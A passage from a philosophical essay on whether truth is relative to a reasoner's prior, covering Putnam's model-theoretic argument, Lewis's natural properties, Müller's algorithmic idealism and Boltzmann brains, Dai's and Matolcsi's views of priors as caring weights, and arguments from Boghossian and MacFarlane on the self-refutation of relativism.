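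Putnam's own solution was to give up the idea that a language in use still needs an interpretation. On his new view, understanding a sentence means knowing what would verify it, and "'cat' refers to cats" is trivial. He called the position internal realism and identified truth with an idealized form of rational acceptability. It follows that an ideal theory can't be false, but anyone who rejects verificationism will want a reason to accept this account of truth.

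Lewis thinks most of realism would survive even if Putnam's argument succeeded. There would still be a world with many parts, and we would not have created those parts. As he writes, "We make theories, not worlds." But our words would have too many acceptable interpretations, so it would be too easy for a theory to be true.

### Natural properties

Lewis took the argument to refute one view of how words get their references. Suppose a detective introduces the name "Jack the Ripper" for whoever committed certain murders. The description fixes who the name refers to, but only because words like "murder" already have references. If we tried to introduce our whole vocabulary this way, by letting it refer to whatever makes our total theory true, we would have no older words to rely on, and almost any world would make the theory true. Lewis called this view global descriptivism and concluded that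 reference must involve something more. (*A Note on Global Descriptivism and Putnam's Model-Theoretic Argument* argues that he conceded too much, because on any reasonable reading global descriptivism does not imply that an ideal theory must be true.)

Lewis looked for the missing constraint in the things we refer to. Most collections of things are arbitrary, but the members of a few really resemble one another. He called the properties behind such resemblances natural. The most natural are those of fundamental physics, such as mass and charge. Other properties are less natural the longer it takes to define them in those terms, so being a cat is much less natural than having a charge but much more natural than being a cat\*. Lewis held that the intended interpretation is the one that best combines making our theory true with assigning natural properties to our words. He took this idea from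 G. H. Merrill, who recommended it to realists but was not a realist himself.

On this account an ideal theory can be false, because the interpretations that make it true may all use properties that are too unnatural. The account also implies that "green" refers to green rather than grue, even though both fit every emerald examined so far. And if green things resemble one another in a way that grue things do not, then a future that resembles the past is one in which newly examined emeralds are green rather than grue. This does not show that the future will resemble the past, so Hume's problem remains.

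Lewis (1983), in *New Work for a Theory of Universals*, applied the same idea to thought. He represented a person's outlook by giving each possible world a prior probability and a score for how desirable it is. Suppose that every world with grains has a twin without them in which Otto has the same evidence and does the same things. If we swap both numbers between each world and its twin, the new numbers explain everything Otto does and says just as well, but they represent him as a firm believer in grains. Lewis concluded that behaviour alone can't determine what someone believes, and that the correct interpretation has to favour reasonable beliefs about natural properties. If he is right, a relativist can't easily treat priors as more basic than the world's own divisions, because Otto's prior depends partly on those divisions.

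Lewis's main argument for natural properties is that our words plainly have fairly definite references, so something must make this possible. That is a good reason to think something constrains reference, but the constraint might be causal. Lewis also used natural properties in his account of the laws of nature, which he took to be the regularities in whichever true system best combines simplicity with information. But we can make any system S trivially simple by inventing a predicate F that applies to everything in worlds where S holds and to nothing in other worlds. "Everything is F" then states the whole of S. This is the same trick as rigging a universal computer so that a complicated hypothesis has a one-bit program. Lewis ruled it out by requiring the system's basic vocabulary to refer to natural properties.

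This usefulness counts for less if other accounts can do the same work. *No Work For a Theory of Universals* (2015) develops versions of Lewis's theories of laws, causation and reference that do without perfectly natural properties. It is also hard to see how an observation could confirm that a property is natural, as it is with Sider's best meaning for "there is". Lewis replied to egalitarians about properties that physicists profess to discover which properties are special, and that egalitarianism leaves it unclear what they have discovered. His reply has some force, but someone who started with different ideas about which vocabulary is simple could still resist it.

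### Putnam's change of mind

Putnam later abandoned internal realism for what he called natural or common-sense realism. In *The Model-Theoretic Argument and the Search for Common Sense Realism*, he still maintained that his argument had contained no fallacy. He thought the fault lay in some of its assumptions, which almost all philosophers since Descartes had shared and his critics had never questioned. Wright (2000), in *Truth as Sort of Epistemic*, asks whether natural realism's account of truth differs at all from that of metaphysical realism.

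By 2015 Putnam had gone further. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Challenges to Metaphysical Realism* quotes him as writing that "'Realism and Reason' was wrong" and that a statement we are entitled to accept as part of our best theory might be false without anyone being able to find out. The notes suggest that statements about the past may have helped to change his mind. He had already called it "radically misguided" in 1992 to make the truth of a historical claim depend on whether anyone could settle it in the future. If that is right, it can be true that the coin in the melted box lay heads up, even though the best future theory could include that fact only by luck.

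## Views that start from the prior and derive the world

The physicist Markus Müller starts his theory, algorithmic idealism, from a prior like Solomonoff's and derives the appearance of a shared external world from it. He asks what one should expect to experience next, whereas physicists usually ask what is the case in the world. Putnam and his critics, by contrast, could all assume that there was a world when they argued about how words connect with it.

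He introduces the question with a story set in 2048. A dying patient has paid a company to scan their brain and run it in a computer simulation, and asks the doctor whether they will really wake up there. The doctor, a former physicist, laughs and says that there is a human being now, there will be a computer running a simulation later, and there is nothing else to know. Trying the procedure on other people wouldn't answer the question, because every simulated person would report having woken up, whether they were the original person or a replica with the same memories.

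Müller finds it absurd to say that the patient's question has no definite answer, as one might say of whether viruses are alive, because the patient can go through with the procedure and see what happens. The doctor might reply that this assumes somebody will be there to see it. Müller also takes the local friendliness theorem as a sign that different observers' experiences may not all fit into one world.

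### Two postulates and a string of bits

Müller's first postulate concerns self states, which are abstract patterns that each contain everything about an observer at one moment, including memories they are not conscious of. A self state does not contain the craters on the far side of the Moon, unless the observer has seen a photograph of them. Self states need not belong to conscious beings, and Müller applies the idea to the whole planet Earth. He denies that the pattern exists in a particular brain at a particular place, although most philosophers who think of a person as a pattern believe it does. *Realism about the external world* (McQueen and Müller, 2026) puts his view as "You are an unembedded pattern." The paper is a structured debate in which Kelvin McQueen defends realism and Müller defends idealism.

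According to the second postulate, an observer in state x moves at random to another state y, and the chance of each y is fixed by a universal method of induction, one that works in a very wide range of conceivable environments. The mathematics of such a method normally describes what a reasoner ought to believe, but here it serves as a law of nature. In *Law without law*, Müller gives the example of an insect crawling over the edge of a table. The insect has a large chance of experiencing a fall next, although it is too simple to have beliefs about falling.

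He has worked out one version in detail, the bit model. A self state is a finite string of 0s and 1s, and each step adds one bit. The chance that the bit b comes after the string x is

P(b | x) = M_U(xb) / ( M_U(x0) + M_U(x1) ),

where M_U is the Solomonoff prior for a universal computer U fed with random bits. The chance of b is high if short programs that print x go on to print b. After a long run of n ones, for example, the chance that a 0 comes next is roughly 1/n for most values of n.

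The predictions don't depend on how one encodes an observer as a string. For example, someone could swap every 0 and 1, so that 0011111 became 1100000, without changing them. A string's meaning comes from how easily a computer can get from it to other strings. Müller compares the bits to coordinates in general relativity, which physicists can also relabel without changing any prediction.

### How a world appears

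Suppose W is a world whose laws a computer could simulate, including any element of chance. Suppose also that some computable rule tracks one growing string in W, such as the record in somebody's brain. The world and the rule together give probabilities μ for how the string will grow. Let K(μ) be the length of the shortest program that produces data with those probabilities. Müller proved that, with a probability of at least 2^(−K(μ)),

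P(b | x₁…xₙ) − μ(b | x₁…xₙ) goes to 0 as n grows.

In that case, the observer's chances become practically the same as those of somebody living in W. The main idea of the proof takes two steps:

1. With probability 2^(−K(μ)), the random bits fed to the computer begin with the shortest program for μ, and the computer then prints data with the probabilities μ. So P gives every event at least 2^(−K(μ)) times the probability that μ gives it.
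2. By Solomonoff's own theorem, if μ really does generate the data, his predictions approach those of μ with probability 1. The event that they do so has probability 1 under μ, and therefore at least 2^(−K(μ)) under P.

A world with a 10-bit program thus has at least about a one in a thousand chance, and a world with a 40-bit program at least about a one in a trillion chance. Müller concludes that observers should not be surprised to find simple laws of nature. But the theorem doesn't show that these minimum chances add up to 1, so some observers might never settle into any computable world. The theorem also applies only in the long run, and only to strings that grow without ever losing a bit.

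On this view no machine is running W, but an observer can predict their experiences by pretending to live in it. Müller calls such worlds extremely convenient fictions. He also thinks it meaningless to ask whether one lives in basic reality or in a perfect, undisturbed simulation of it, since the chances are the same either way. The same reasoning applies to grains. If Vera's and Otto's hypotheses predict the same observations, they yield the same μ, and nothing in the theory could make one hypothesis right rather than the other.

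The prior in the second postulate is not anybody's opinion, and Vera's even odds and Otto's thousand to one don't appear anywhere in the theory. So the theory is not what a relativist about priors was looking for, though it may seem to be. Müller insists that truth does not depend on who is speaking, and he compares how chances vary between observers to how lengths vary between frames in special relativity.

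### Two observers, and when their worlds come apart

Suppose Vera's experience fits a world W, in which she sees Otto. From the laws of W, she can calculate how likely she is to see Otto watching the sun rise tomorrow. Otto's own chance of experiencing a sunrise depends only on his self state. A realist assumes the two probabilities agree, but Müller has to prove it. W is computable, so Solomonoff's theorem applies to the string in Otto's brain too. As that string grows, Otto's first-person chances approach the ones Vera calculates, with probability 1 under the laws of W. For a finite string, the two nearly agree if Otto's state contains much more information than the shortest program that simulates how that state changes in W. Müller thinks the people we ordinarily meet satisfy this condition.

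The two can also differ. Suppose Vera runs a simulated world on her computer and puts a giant pink rabbit next to the house of one of its inhabitants, Charlie. On Vera's screen, Charlie looks astonished. But Charlie's self state just before this fits a simple world without such rabbits, so by induction Charlie herself will most probably go on living in a world without one. Müller calls the astonished figure on the screen a probabilistic changeling. The figure's experiences are as real as anyone's, but Charlie was very unlikely to become that figure.

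By the same reasoning, switching off an undisturbed simulation would leave its inhabitants' chances almost unchanged. Sienicki (2026) warns in *Algorithmic Idealism I* against inferring that switching it off would be morally harmless. Vera could not tell from anything she observed whether the original Charlie had gone elsewhere, so the consequence is hard to refute, but for the same reason there is little reason to believe it.

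### Boltzmann brains

Müller applies his view mainly to a problem in cosmology. If matter drifts about at random for long enough, some of it will occasionally form a working brain with a full set of false memories, which cosmologists call a Boltzmann brain. In some models of the universe, these vastly outnumber the brains that evolved on planets. Suppose that for every ordinary brain in Vera's present state there are 10¹⁰⁰ Boltzmann brains in the same state. Elga has proposed that people should divide their credence evenly among all the observers they might be, for all they can tell. Vera should then be almost certain that she is a Boltzmann brain. But then her memories of learning physics are probably false, and she has lost her reason for believing the model. The physicist Sean Carroll calls this cognitive instability. Some cosmologists would reject any model that leads to it.

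McQueen and Müller give the idealist's answer. We can get the number of brains of each kind from physics, but the rule of dividing credence evenly among them is an extra assumption. On Müller's view, Vera is her self state, which both kinds of brain encode. Asking which brain she is would be like asking whether the number five is the number of fingers on her left hand or on her right. She can still ask what will happen to her next. Some possible strings for the next hundred bits she receives describe ordinary life on Earth, and others describe a sudden burst of radiation as everything falls apart. In the bit model, the ordinary strings together are far more probable because they continue the regularities already in her state.

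The run of ones gives a rough idea of why. If each 1 stands for an ordinary moment, then after a billion of them the chance that the next moment is different is about one in a billion, however many Boltzmann brains there are. This estimate is accurate only up to a factor that depends on the universal computer.

This is an elegant answer, but a realist could use most of it by rejecting Elga's rule and trusting induction instead of counting. Müller can reply that the realist would then have only a policy for forming beliefs, whereas his own law determines what will happen to Vera, but this is an advantage only if the law is true.

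### Objections to algorithmic idealism

The chances depend on the universal computer U, and Müller counts a claim as a prediction only if it holds for every choice of U, as long as U stays fixed. The theorem about external worlds passes this test, apart from the exact value of K(μ). Read strictly, the test rules out claims about Vera's next moment, because someone could rig a universal computer V on which a one-bit program produces Vera's present state followed by a burst of radiation, making the radiation almost certain on V.

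Müller compares his practice to that of physicists who rely on some quantity being small without defining "small". That would be a fair defence of a method of prediction, since most people would agree that V is rigged, but it is less convincing for a law of nature. If U and V give different chances and there is no fact about which one is correct, the second postulate does not determine how likely the radiation is. Sienicki considers it an open question whether the predictions will be sharp enough in more realistic models.

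McQueen's first objection in the debate is that the chances are not well defined, because it is unclear what passes from one state to the next. He considers two answers, that selves are fundamental things in addition to their states and that they emerge from patterns of states, and argues that neither works. The second does look difficult. Müller holds that every self state exists as a mathematical object, as every number does, and that physical existence is not a further property it could have or lack. There is also no external record, at the fundamental level, of one state having followed another, so it is hard to say what the chances are chances of.

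Müller's postulates pose a different problem for a relativist, because they are claims about how things fundamentally are, and if they are true, they are true even for people who reject them. Müller keeps the independent structure that defines metaphysical realism, but proposes that it consists of patterns and a law about how they follow one another, instead of matter in space. He also doesn't answer Hume's problem of induction. Induction works in his theory because he assumes a law that makes it work, and someone who doubts induction can doubt the law.

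Evidence for the theory is also hard to find. Müller expects it to agree with established physics in ordinary experiments, so the Bayes factor between the two is 1 there. Where it makes different predictions, as in the patient's case, only the person involved could check them. He argues that success in the ordinary cases would justify trust in the strange ones, but established physics has the same successes. The theory would gain support if it explained something physicists now have to assume. Müller hopes to derive parts of quantum theory from it, and has some preliminary results that depend on special constructions. The theory could also fail. People forget things, which is impossible in the bit model, and nobody has yet proved the same theorems for a model that allows forgetting.

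Sienicki's paper shows how easy it is to overstate Müller's results. The 2024 version treated proposed solutions as established results, came too close to equating algorithmic probabilities with quantum ones, and drew conclusions about personal identity that the postulates don't support. Sienicki withdrew several such claims in an August 2026 revision, which describes algorithmic idealism as a research programme whose strongest theorems hold only for the bit model.

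### Four readings of a prior over worlds

Müller uses one prior for everyone and makes it a law. Wei Dai (2009), in *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?*, instead asks what a prior over possible worlds could be measuring, and lists four answers he had considered, each with its own difficulty.

| What there is | What Otto's odds of 1,000 to 1 against grains express | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| One possible world is real | Doubt that the real world has grains | It seems arbitrary which world is real, and we know nothing about what selected it |
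| All possible worlds are real | Doubt that he is in one with grains | Nothing favours any world at the start, but infinitely many can't all have equal weight |
| Worlds are real to different degrees | Worlds with grains have little reality | It seems arbitrary which worlds are more real |
| All possible worlds are real | He cares little about worlds with grains | It seems arbitrary which worlds he cares about, but perhaps values may be arbitrary |

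Dai's general complaint is that a prior should represent complete ignorance, yet any particular prior contains information. Solomonoff's, for instance, contains information about which universal computer somebody chose. Dai leans towards the last answer because arbitrariness is less of a problem for it than for the others. It is also the only one of the four on which Otto's odds can't be mistaken. On the others, Otto could be wrong about which world is real, which one he lives in, or how much reality each one has.

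The last answer works because probabilities affect decisions only after we multiply them by values:

score of an action = the sum over worlds of (weight of the world × value of the action's result there).

Suppose someone offers Otto an instrument that would be worth 500 to him if there are grains and would waste 1 if there are none. With a credence of 1/1,001 in grains, his score for buying it is 500/1,001 − 1,000/1,001, which is negative, so he declines. If he instead believes that both kinds of world exist, and cares a thousand times as much about the kind without grains, the calculation is the same and he still declines.

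In the comments on Dai's post, someone asked why people shouldn't then adopt a "wishful thinking" prior and care only about worlds in which everything goes their way. One answer was that people don't choose what they care about. If you became convinced that all possible worlds are real and still wouldn't put your savings into lottery tickets, you may already care more about simple worlds. The questioner remembered trying wishful thinking when younger, and observed that people who try it go on to experience failure. That seems the more important point, because in nearly every world where someone buys the tickets, they lose the money whether or not they care about that world.

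### Caring about quantum branches

The philosopher Hilary Greaves had proposed a similar idea in 2004 for Everett's many-worlds interpretation of quantum theory. Suppose Vera is about to measure a spin, and the Born rule gives 0.9 for up and 0.1 for down. If she accepts Everett's interpretation, she has no doubt about what will happen, since one future Vera will see "up" and another will see "down". Greaves suggested that 0.9 and 0.1 measure how much she should care about each of them. Suppose a bet would win the first Vera £1 and cost the second £5. Weighted this way, the bet is worth 0.9 × £1 − 0.1 × £5 = £0.40, so she should accept it, just as she would if the numbers were ordinary probabilities.

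The weights in this proposal come from physics. Greaves drew on an argument by David Deutsch and David Wallace that a rational person must care about the branches in these proportions, although she conceded that her reading made one of the argument's axioms less plausible. Dai's possible worlds have no such weights, because no physical law connects them. Greaves's Vera also accepts many facts about the world, including an absolute quantum state with all its branches. Her caring measure replaces uncertainty about which result will occur, but not facts about what exists.

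### Whether caring replaces the facts

In the LessWrong post *Probabilities are not the right concept* (2026), David Matolcsi begins with someone who assigns a 50% chance to Bigfoot standing in the next room. Matolcsi wants to call this wrong, not just a matter of taste. He can't justify that with Solomonoff's prior, because on some universal computer Bigfoot's presence next door has a very short description. He then tries to define probabilities by the bets people would accept, but finds that those bets also depend on people's values.

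His example is a well-known puzzle. Researchers put Vera to sleep and toss a fair coin. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and a drug makes her forget each waking. Whenever she wakes, she can choose between a piece of chocolate if the coin landed heads and a piece of chocolate with probability p. Her probability for heads is the p at which she has no preference. If two forgotten chocolates are worth twice as much as one, then

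½ = ½p + ½(2p), so p = 1/3.

If having the same experience twice and forgetting it is worth no more than having it once, only the chance of at least one chocolate matters, and

½ = ½p + ½(1 − (1 − p)²), so p ≈ 0.38.

The "probability" of heads therefore depends on how much Vera values forgotten chocolate. But the coin landed one way, and both calculations assume it was fair. The example shows that betting is a poor way to measure belief when someone may place the same bet twice, not that the result of the toss depends on her values.

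In *An attempted synthesis on probabilities and infinities* (2026), Matolcsi rejects degrees of reality and treats the weights he gives to worlds as part of his morality. Scott Garrabrant had earlier proposed caring about worlds in proportion to their mathematical simplicity. Matolcsi sees no reason to value simplicity that much, so he gives only about 0.1% of his care to worlds ranked by simplicity, a figure he calls made up, and divides the rest among other rankings, such as how dramatic a world is.

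He nonetheless behaves almost exactly like someone who believes in simple physical laws. A sensible policy for all these worlds would be to get a sword if you have seen a lot of dragons and not otherwise. He has seen no dragons, so he follows the part of the policy meant for orderly worlds. He estimates that only 1% of his influence concerns the other worlds. His observations thus affect his choices much as evidence affects a Bayesian's.

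Treating the weights as values also lets Matolcsi overrule them. If places with simpler descriptions got more weight, a civilization could increase its own weight by building the largest obelisk in the universe, since "the people with the largest obelisk" is a short description. He declines to care about obelisks, which nobody could do if the weights measured how real things were. He admits that this freedom has a drawback, since he can adjust the weights until he gets the answer he wants to a puzzle.

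Another post, *PSA* (2026), objects that neither probabilities nor existence should depend entirely on what we prefer. It proposes adding up everything in all possible worlds without weights, using numbers for which infinity plus one is larger than infinity. The philosopher Toby Ord had recently defended using such numbers. But with infinitely many worlds, the total can depend on the order of addition, and the post suggests that the only principled order may come from a universal computer, which would bring back the original problem.

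The caring view removes less than it seems to. "All possible worlds are real" is a very strong claim about what exists, and each of those worlds either has grains or lacks them, whatever anybody cares about. The only question without an answer is which world Otto is in, and even that has an answer unless a single Otto somehow lives in all of them. That assumption also weakened the argument for verificationism from all possible worlds. Someone could give up the claim that the worlds are real and keep the weights only as a guide to action. That would be a form of instrumentalism, and it would leave open whether there are grains. It would also misdescribe Otto, who started at a thousand to one because he thought he probably didn't live in a grainy world, not because he was indifferent to what might happen in one.

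## Truth, error and whether the relativist claim applies to itself

Müller and Dai both describe things that would exist whatever anyone's prior was, such as a law of induction or a collection of real worlds. A relativist who allows no exceptions of this kind holds a simpler thesis:

R: Every truth is true only relative to a prior.

If R is true, we can ask whether it too is true only relative to a prior. If R holds whatever prior we start from, then at least one truth is not relative, so R is false. If R holds relative to some priors but not others, people with the other priors seem to have no reason to accept it. A relativist about priors can hardly claim that R holds for everyone, because coherence permits any credence in a hypothesis that logic doesn't settle. Unless R is a truth of logic, some coherent reasoners will be almost certain that it is false.

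### From Protagoras to Boghossian

Plato raised this problem in his dialogue *Theaetetus*. The philosopher Protagoras had taught that "of all things the measure is man" (translation quoted in Wright 2008, *Relativism about Truth Itself*). Socrates replies that most people think Protagoras is wrong. If every opinion is true for the person who holds it, Protagoras has to grant that theirs is true.

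On one reading, Socrates concludes that Protagoras is wrong without qualification. The premises imply only that he is wrong for the people who disagree with him. MacFarlane (2014), in *Assessment Sensitivity*, says that on this reading the argument is illegitimate because it drops the qualification. He thinks Plato was probably attacking a different view, that whatever seems true to anyone is true without qualification. That view does refute itself, and it would also make space both grainy and not grainy if Vera and Otto firmly disagreed about it.

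The philosopher Steven Hales derived a contradiction from relativism by adding the principle that whatever is absolutely true relative to somebody is absolutely true. Suppose it is true relative to Otto that "there are no grains" is absolutely true. Then, by Hales's principle, "there are no grains" is absolutely true, so not everything is relative. But it's unclear why a relativist should accept the principle.

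Thomas Bennigson described a model in which relativism does not refute itself. In it, a claim is absolutely true for someone if it is true in every framework they can reach from their own. Suppose "there are grains" is true in Vera's framework and false in Otto's, and that Vera can reach both while Otto can reach only his own. Then neither answer is absolutely true for Vera, but "there are no grains" is absolutely true for Otto. Vera can consistently deny that either answer is absolutely true while accepting that her denial is false relative to Otto.

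This works for a thesis about grains but is harder to apply to R. "Either there are grains or there are not" holds in both frameworks, so it is absolutely true even for Vera. To avoid this, the frameworks would have to disagree about logic, but coherent priors can't, because they all give logical truths a probability of 1.

Other critics have argued that relativists contradict themselves by asserting anything at all. Myles Burnyeat thought that every assertion involves a commitment to absolute truth. A relativist can reply that she presents her claims only as true for herself. MacFarlane thinks this reply may work, but the relativist must then explain how presenting a claim as true for oneself differs from asserting, absolutely, that it is true for oneself.

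### An endless series of priors

Paul Boghossian rejected the traditional argument and proposed another, which Maurin, in *What's Wrong with Global Cognitive Relativism?*, examines in detail. His example was the claim that there have been dinosaurs, but it applies equally to grains:

1. There are grains.
2. Relative to prior A, there are grains.
3. Relative to prior B, it is the case that relative to prior A there are grains.

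A relativist says line 1 can be true only in the sense of line 2. But if line 2 is true absolutely, R is false, so line 2 must be true only in the sense of line 3, and so on without end. (A and B might be the same prior.) Boghossian concluded that, for a relativist, even a simple sentence must have an infinitely long meaning that nobody could express or understand.

Maurin is not a relativist, but she thinks this argument fails. "There are grains" could have its ordinary, finite meaning, and each line could be true because of the next. That gives infinitely many short claims instead of one infinite claim. Some philosophers think justification works this way, with each belief supported by a further reason and no reason being the last. Jonathan Schaffer objects to a similar chain, in which each thing depends on another for its existence, because being would then be "infinitely deferred, never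 achieved". Ross Cameron shares the worry but treats the demand for a starting point as a rule of thumb, like the preference for simple explanations. Maurin sees no stronger reason to demand a starting point for truth.

She may be right about relativism in general, but a relativist about priors can seldom keep the series going. Vera's prior about the coin, combined with three heads in ten tosses, implies an estimate of 1/3. This implication is a matter of arithmetic, and every coherent prior gives it a probability of 1. So if "relative to prior A" means "implied by A and the data", the series stops at line 2 with a truth that holds for everyone, and R is false.

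### Restricting the thesis

Relativists can avoid the problem by claiming less. In *Relativism and Reflexivity*, Lockie (2003) accepts that weaker varieties of relativism do not refute themselves. For instance, someone can say that claims about what is tasty are true only relative to a person's tastes, and that this statement is absolutely true. The statement is not a claim about what is tasty, so it doesn't apply to itself.

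The relativist thesis would then become "A claim about how the world fundamentally is can be true only relative to a prior." It is much less clear that this version doesn't apply to itself, because the claim that the world has no fundamental structure independent of priors seems to be a claim about how the world fundamentally is.

A relativist could reply that the thesis is only about what our sentences mean. But Boghossian points out that this leaves open whether there are absolute facts that our language doesn't describe. Space might then have grains in an absolute sense, and physicists would only need better words to describe them.

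The restricted thesis also presupposes absolute facts about reasoners, their priors and their data. Vera's prior is a feature of her brain, and if space consists of grains, so does the space her brain occupies. The relativist has to hold that there is an absolute fact that Vera gave grains even odds, but no absolute fact about what she is ultimately made of. This may be consistent, but it is hard to explain what the facts about her depend on. If the relativist answers that priors are themselves fundamental, then it is an absolute fact that the world fundamentally contains priors.

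Another restriction limits relativism to the claim that what the data justify depends on a prior, and treats facts about what follows from each prior as absolute. Most Bayesians could accept this. It resembles what Boghossian calls absolutist relativism, which he illustrates with table manners. Slurping noodles is polite in Tokyo and rude elsewhere, but both judgments rest on a single rule that everyone should follow certain local customs. Similarly, subjective Bayesians hold that everyone should update their own prior on the evidence, and this rule leads Vera and Otto to different odds.

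Boghossian warns that someone who admits one absolute moral rule will find it hard to explain why there are no others. A subjective Bayesian faces the same problem about reasoning. Once they accept coherence as binding on everyone, an objective Bayesian can ask why the principle of indifference is not binding too. A stricter relativist would deny that even the rule of updating is absolutely correct, but Boghossian (2007) thinks it is hard to maintain a non-absolutist attitude towards one's own standards of reasoning. Either way, a relativist who accepts this restriction no longer claims that facts are relative, only that justification is.

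A bolder relativist could accept that R is only relatively true and recommend it anyway. Boghossian himself suggested that R might be true relative to a theory "that it pays for us all to accept". Peter van Inwagen answered that it's easy to see the advantage of believing that lions eat meat, but hard to see what practical difference believing R would make. Bayesians face a version of this difficulty, because R and its denial predict the same observations, so no track record could favour either. Even if accepting R were useful, the relativist would have to say whether it is useful absolutely or only relative to a prior.

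### Truth that depends on who assesses

MacFarlane has worked out the most precise form of relativism about truth. In *Making Sense of Relative Truth*, MacFarlane (2005) notes that making truth depend on some parameter isn't enough for relativism. "I have been to China" is true when some people say it and false when others do, and nobody finds that philosophically troubling. Whether a view is relativist depends on where the parameter's value comes from.

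MacFarlane's example is the sentence "Helen was beautiful at the beginning of the Trojan War." An absolutist thinks its truth depends on the one correct standard of beauty, a contextualist thinks it depends on the speaker's standard, and MacFarlane's relativist thinks it depends on the standard of whoever is assessing the sentence. On the relativist's view, a single statement can be true as assessed by Vera and false as assessed by Otto. MacFarlane calls such sentences assessment-sensitive.

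On his account, a speaker who asserts something is committed to withdrawing it if somebody later shows that it is untrue by the standard the speaker holds then. Suppose a child says that liquorice is tasty and comes to hate it as an adult. A contextualist would let the old statement stand, since it was true by the child's tastes. If "tasty" is assessment-sensitive, the adult should take it back.

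A language with assessment-sensitive words seems possible, and we can describe it without contradicting ourselves. MacFarlane supposes that we describe it in a language that has no such words. He also says that assuming facts about people's mental states are relative wouldn't help explain relative truth. His theory therefore treats what people said, and what standards they hold, as ordinary facts. Wright (2016) observes in *Assessment-Sensitivity* that MacFarlane, unlike Protagoras, makes no general claim about the metaphysics of truth.

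Some critics think even this modest view fails. *Relative Correctness* (Marques) argues that rational, sincere speakers are not bound by standards of correctness that vary with the assessor. *Assessment Sensitivity about Future Contingents, Vindication and Self-Refutation* (Besson and Hattiangadi, 2019) argues that the view refutes itself when MacFarlane applies it to statements about an open future.

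Even if they are wrong, "there are grains" is not much like "liquorice is tasty". I am entitled to call liquorice tasty just because I like it. Otto's low prior may explain why he denies that there are grains, but other physicists would not accept it as showing that there are none. They would expect him to give a reason about space. A community could decide to talk about grains as people talk about liquorice, but it would then be talking about its own expectations rather than space.

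### Surprise and correction

Hilary Putnam argued that a relativist cannot distinguish being right from thinking one is right. MacFarlane answers that this refutes only someone who takes "true for Otto" to mean "Otto believes it". If truth is relative to Otto's prior, he can still make mistakes, for instance by miscalculating. Suppose his prior for a coin's chance of heads is Beta(90, 10) and he sees 30 heads in 100 tosses. He should then estimate the chance at 0.6, so if he says 0.7, he is wrong by his own standard.

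But people also make mistakes without miscalculating anything. Before the first ten tosses, Otto's prior gave a probability of about 0.997 to at least six heads. By the 0.99 standard suggested earlier, it was a fact relative to his prior that there would be at least six, but there were only three. This surprised him because the result depended on how the coin landed, not on his prior, which had made it unlikely.

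The relativist could make truth relative to a prior and some data together, so that the surprising result changes what is true for Otto. The same problem then arises for the data. If it is simply a fact that the coin landed heads three times, some facts do not depend on priors. If what the data were also depends on a prior, the relativist has to explain why Otto could not keep his expectations by choosing a prior on which he saw nine heads.

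This relativist also has trouble describing correction. In 1904, Ostwald treated atoms as a useful picture, but Perrin's experiments later changed his mind. If truth is relative to the prior and data a person has at the time, his doubts may have been true for him in 1904 and false for him a few years later. His change of mind would then be like no longer saying "it is Tuesday" once Wednesday comes. MacFarlane's semantics does better, since it lets Ostwald judge his earlier claim untrue by his later standard. But it doesn't explain why the later standard is an improvement, which is ordinarily explained by there having been atoms all along.

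A more promising suggestion is that a claim is true relative to a prior if an ideal reasoner with that prior would be justified in believing it after seeing all possible evidence. People can then be wrong about most things, because they have not yet seen all of it. Bennigson defended relativism partly on these grounds, arguing that communities with different starting assumptions might move towards different final beliefs as they gather evidence. MacFarlane adds that this could happen even if they shared every observation, because their prior probabilities might differ.

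By the merging theorem, such communities would come to agree about future observations, provided neither had ruled out anything the other thought possible. If the two hypotheses about grains are empirically equivalent, the communities would differ only on questions like that one. The mathematics of priors seems to suit this form of relativism best. But it still assumes facts about what the observations would be. It also rests on a definition of truth that MacFarlane finds implausible, because it seems coherent that even ideal enquirers could never discover some truths, perhaps including whether the number of dinosaurs was odd or even.

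### Whether Vera and Otto still disagree

In an unpublished manuscript, the logician Gottlob Frege objected that if a thought were true only for the person who held it, different people's opinions could never contradict one another. Many relativists hope to avoid this consequence by showing that two people can disagree without either being mistaken, as seems possible when they argue about whether a cheese tastes good.

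Boghossian takes an argument against them from the philosopher Mark Richard. Suppose Vera has come to believe firmly that there are grains, and Otto that there are none:

1. Vera judges that there are grains, so she must also judge that it is true that there are grains.
2. She must therefore judge that "there are no grains" is false.
3. Anyone who believes something false is mistaken, so she must judge that Otto is mistaken.

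But Otto has updated correctly, so if he is mistaken, Vera must blame his prior. She then has to think that some priors are more correct than others, which a relativist denies. She could instead reject the third step and say that people make a mistake only if they believe something untrue from their own perspective. Boghossian replies that Vera and Otto would then not disagree, just as someone who says "it is morning" in the morning doesn't disagree with someone who says "it is afternoon" in the afternoon.

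The comparison isn't quite fair to MacFarlane. The two people talking about the time are making different claims. On his view, Vera and Otto take opposite sides on one claim, and from each one's perspective the other's assertion is untrue. This may be all the disagreement there is about cheese. Dugas (2018) doubts even that, arguing in *Relativism, Faultlessness, and the Epistemology of Disagreement* that the kind of faultlessness Max Kölbel's relativism allows conflicts with our ordinary idea of it.

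Physicists seem to want more in the case of grains. After the measurements, Vera gives grains a probability of 10/11 and Otto gives them 1/101. Statisticians often measure the inaccuracy of such credences by their squared distance from the truth, which counts as 1 if the hypothesis holds and 0 if it doesn't.

| | Vera's inaccuracy | Otto's inaccuracy |
|---|---|---|
| If there are grains | 0.008 | 0.98 |
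| If there are no grains | 0.83 | 0.0001 |

If there is a fact about grains, one of them is much closer to the truth, even if nobody can ever find out which. Without such a fact, neither row describes their situation, and there is no such thing as being closer to the truth.

### What theories of truth contribute

On the correspondence theory, a claim is true if it matches reality, which makes relative truth hard to understand. Jack Meiland proposed that "true for Jones" means "corresponds to reality for Jones". When critics asked what that meant, he answered that absolutists cannot explain "corresponds to reality" either. MacFarlane thinks this reply is fair but explains nothing.

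Deflationists think there is little more to say about truth than this:

The proposition that there are grains is true if and only if there are grains.

"There are grains" is true if and only if there are grains, and the same schema holds for every other proposition. We need the word "true" because it lets us endorse claims without repeating them, as in "everything Vera said is true". The schema is a problem for relative truth. John Fox asked whether it also holds for "true for Vera" and "true for Otto". If it does, "there are grains" is true for Vera if and only if there are grains, and likewise for Otto. It is then true for both of them or for neither, so adding their names makes no difference. If the schema doesn't hold, "true for Vera" is not obviously a kind of truth.

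MacFarlane allows relativists to keep the schema for the ordinary word "true" and use "true relative to a perspective" as a separate technical term. They then have to explain how the two terms are related, and his account of assertion is meant to do that.

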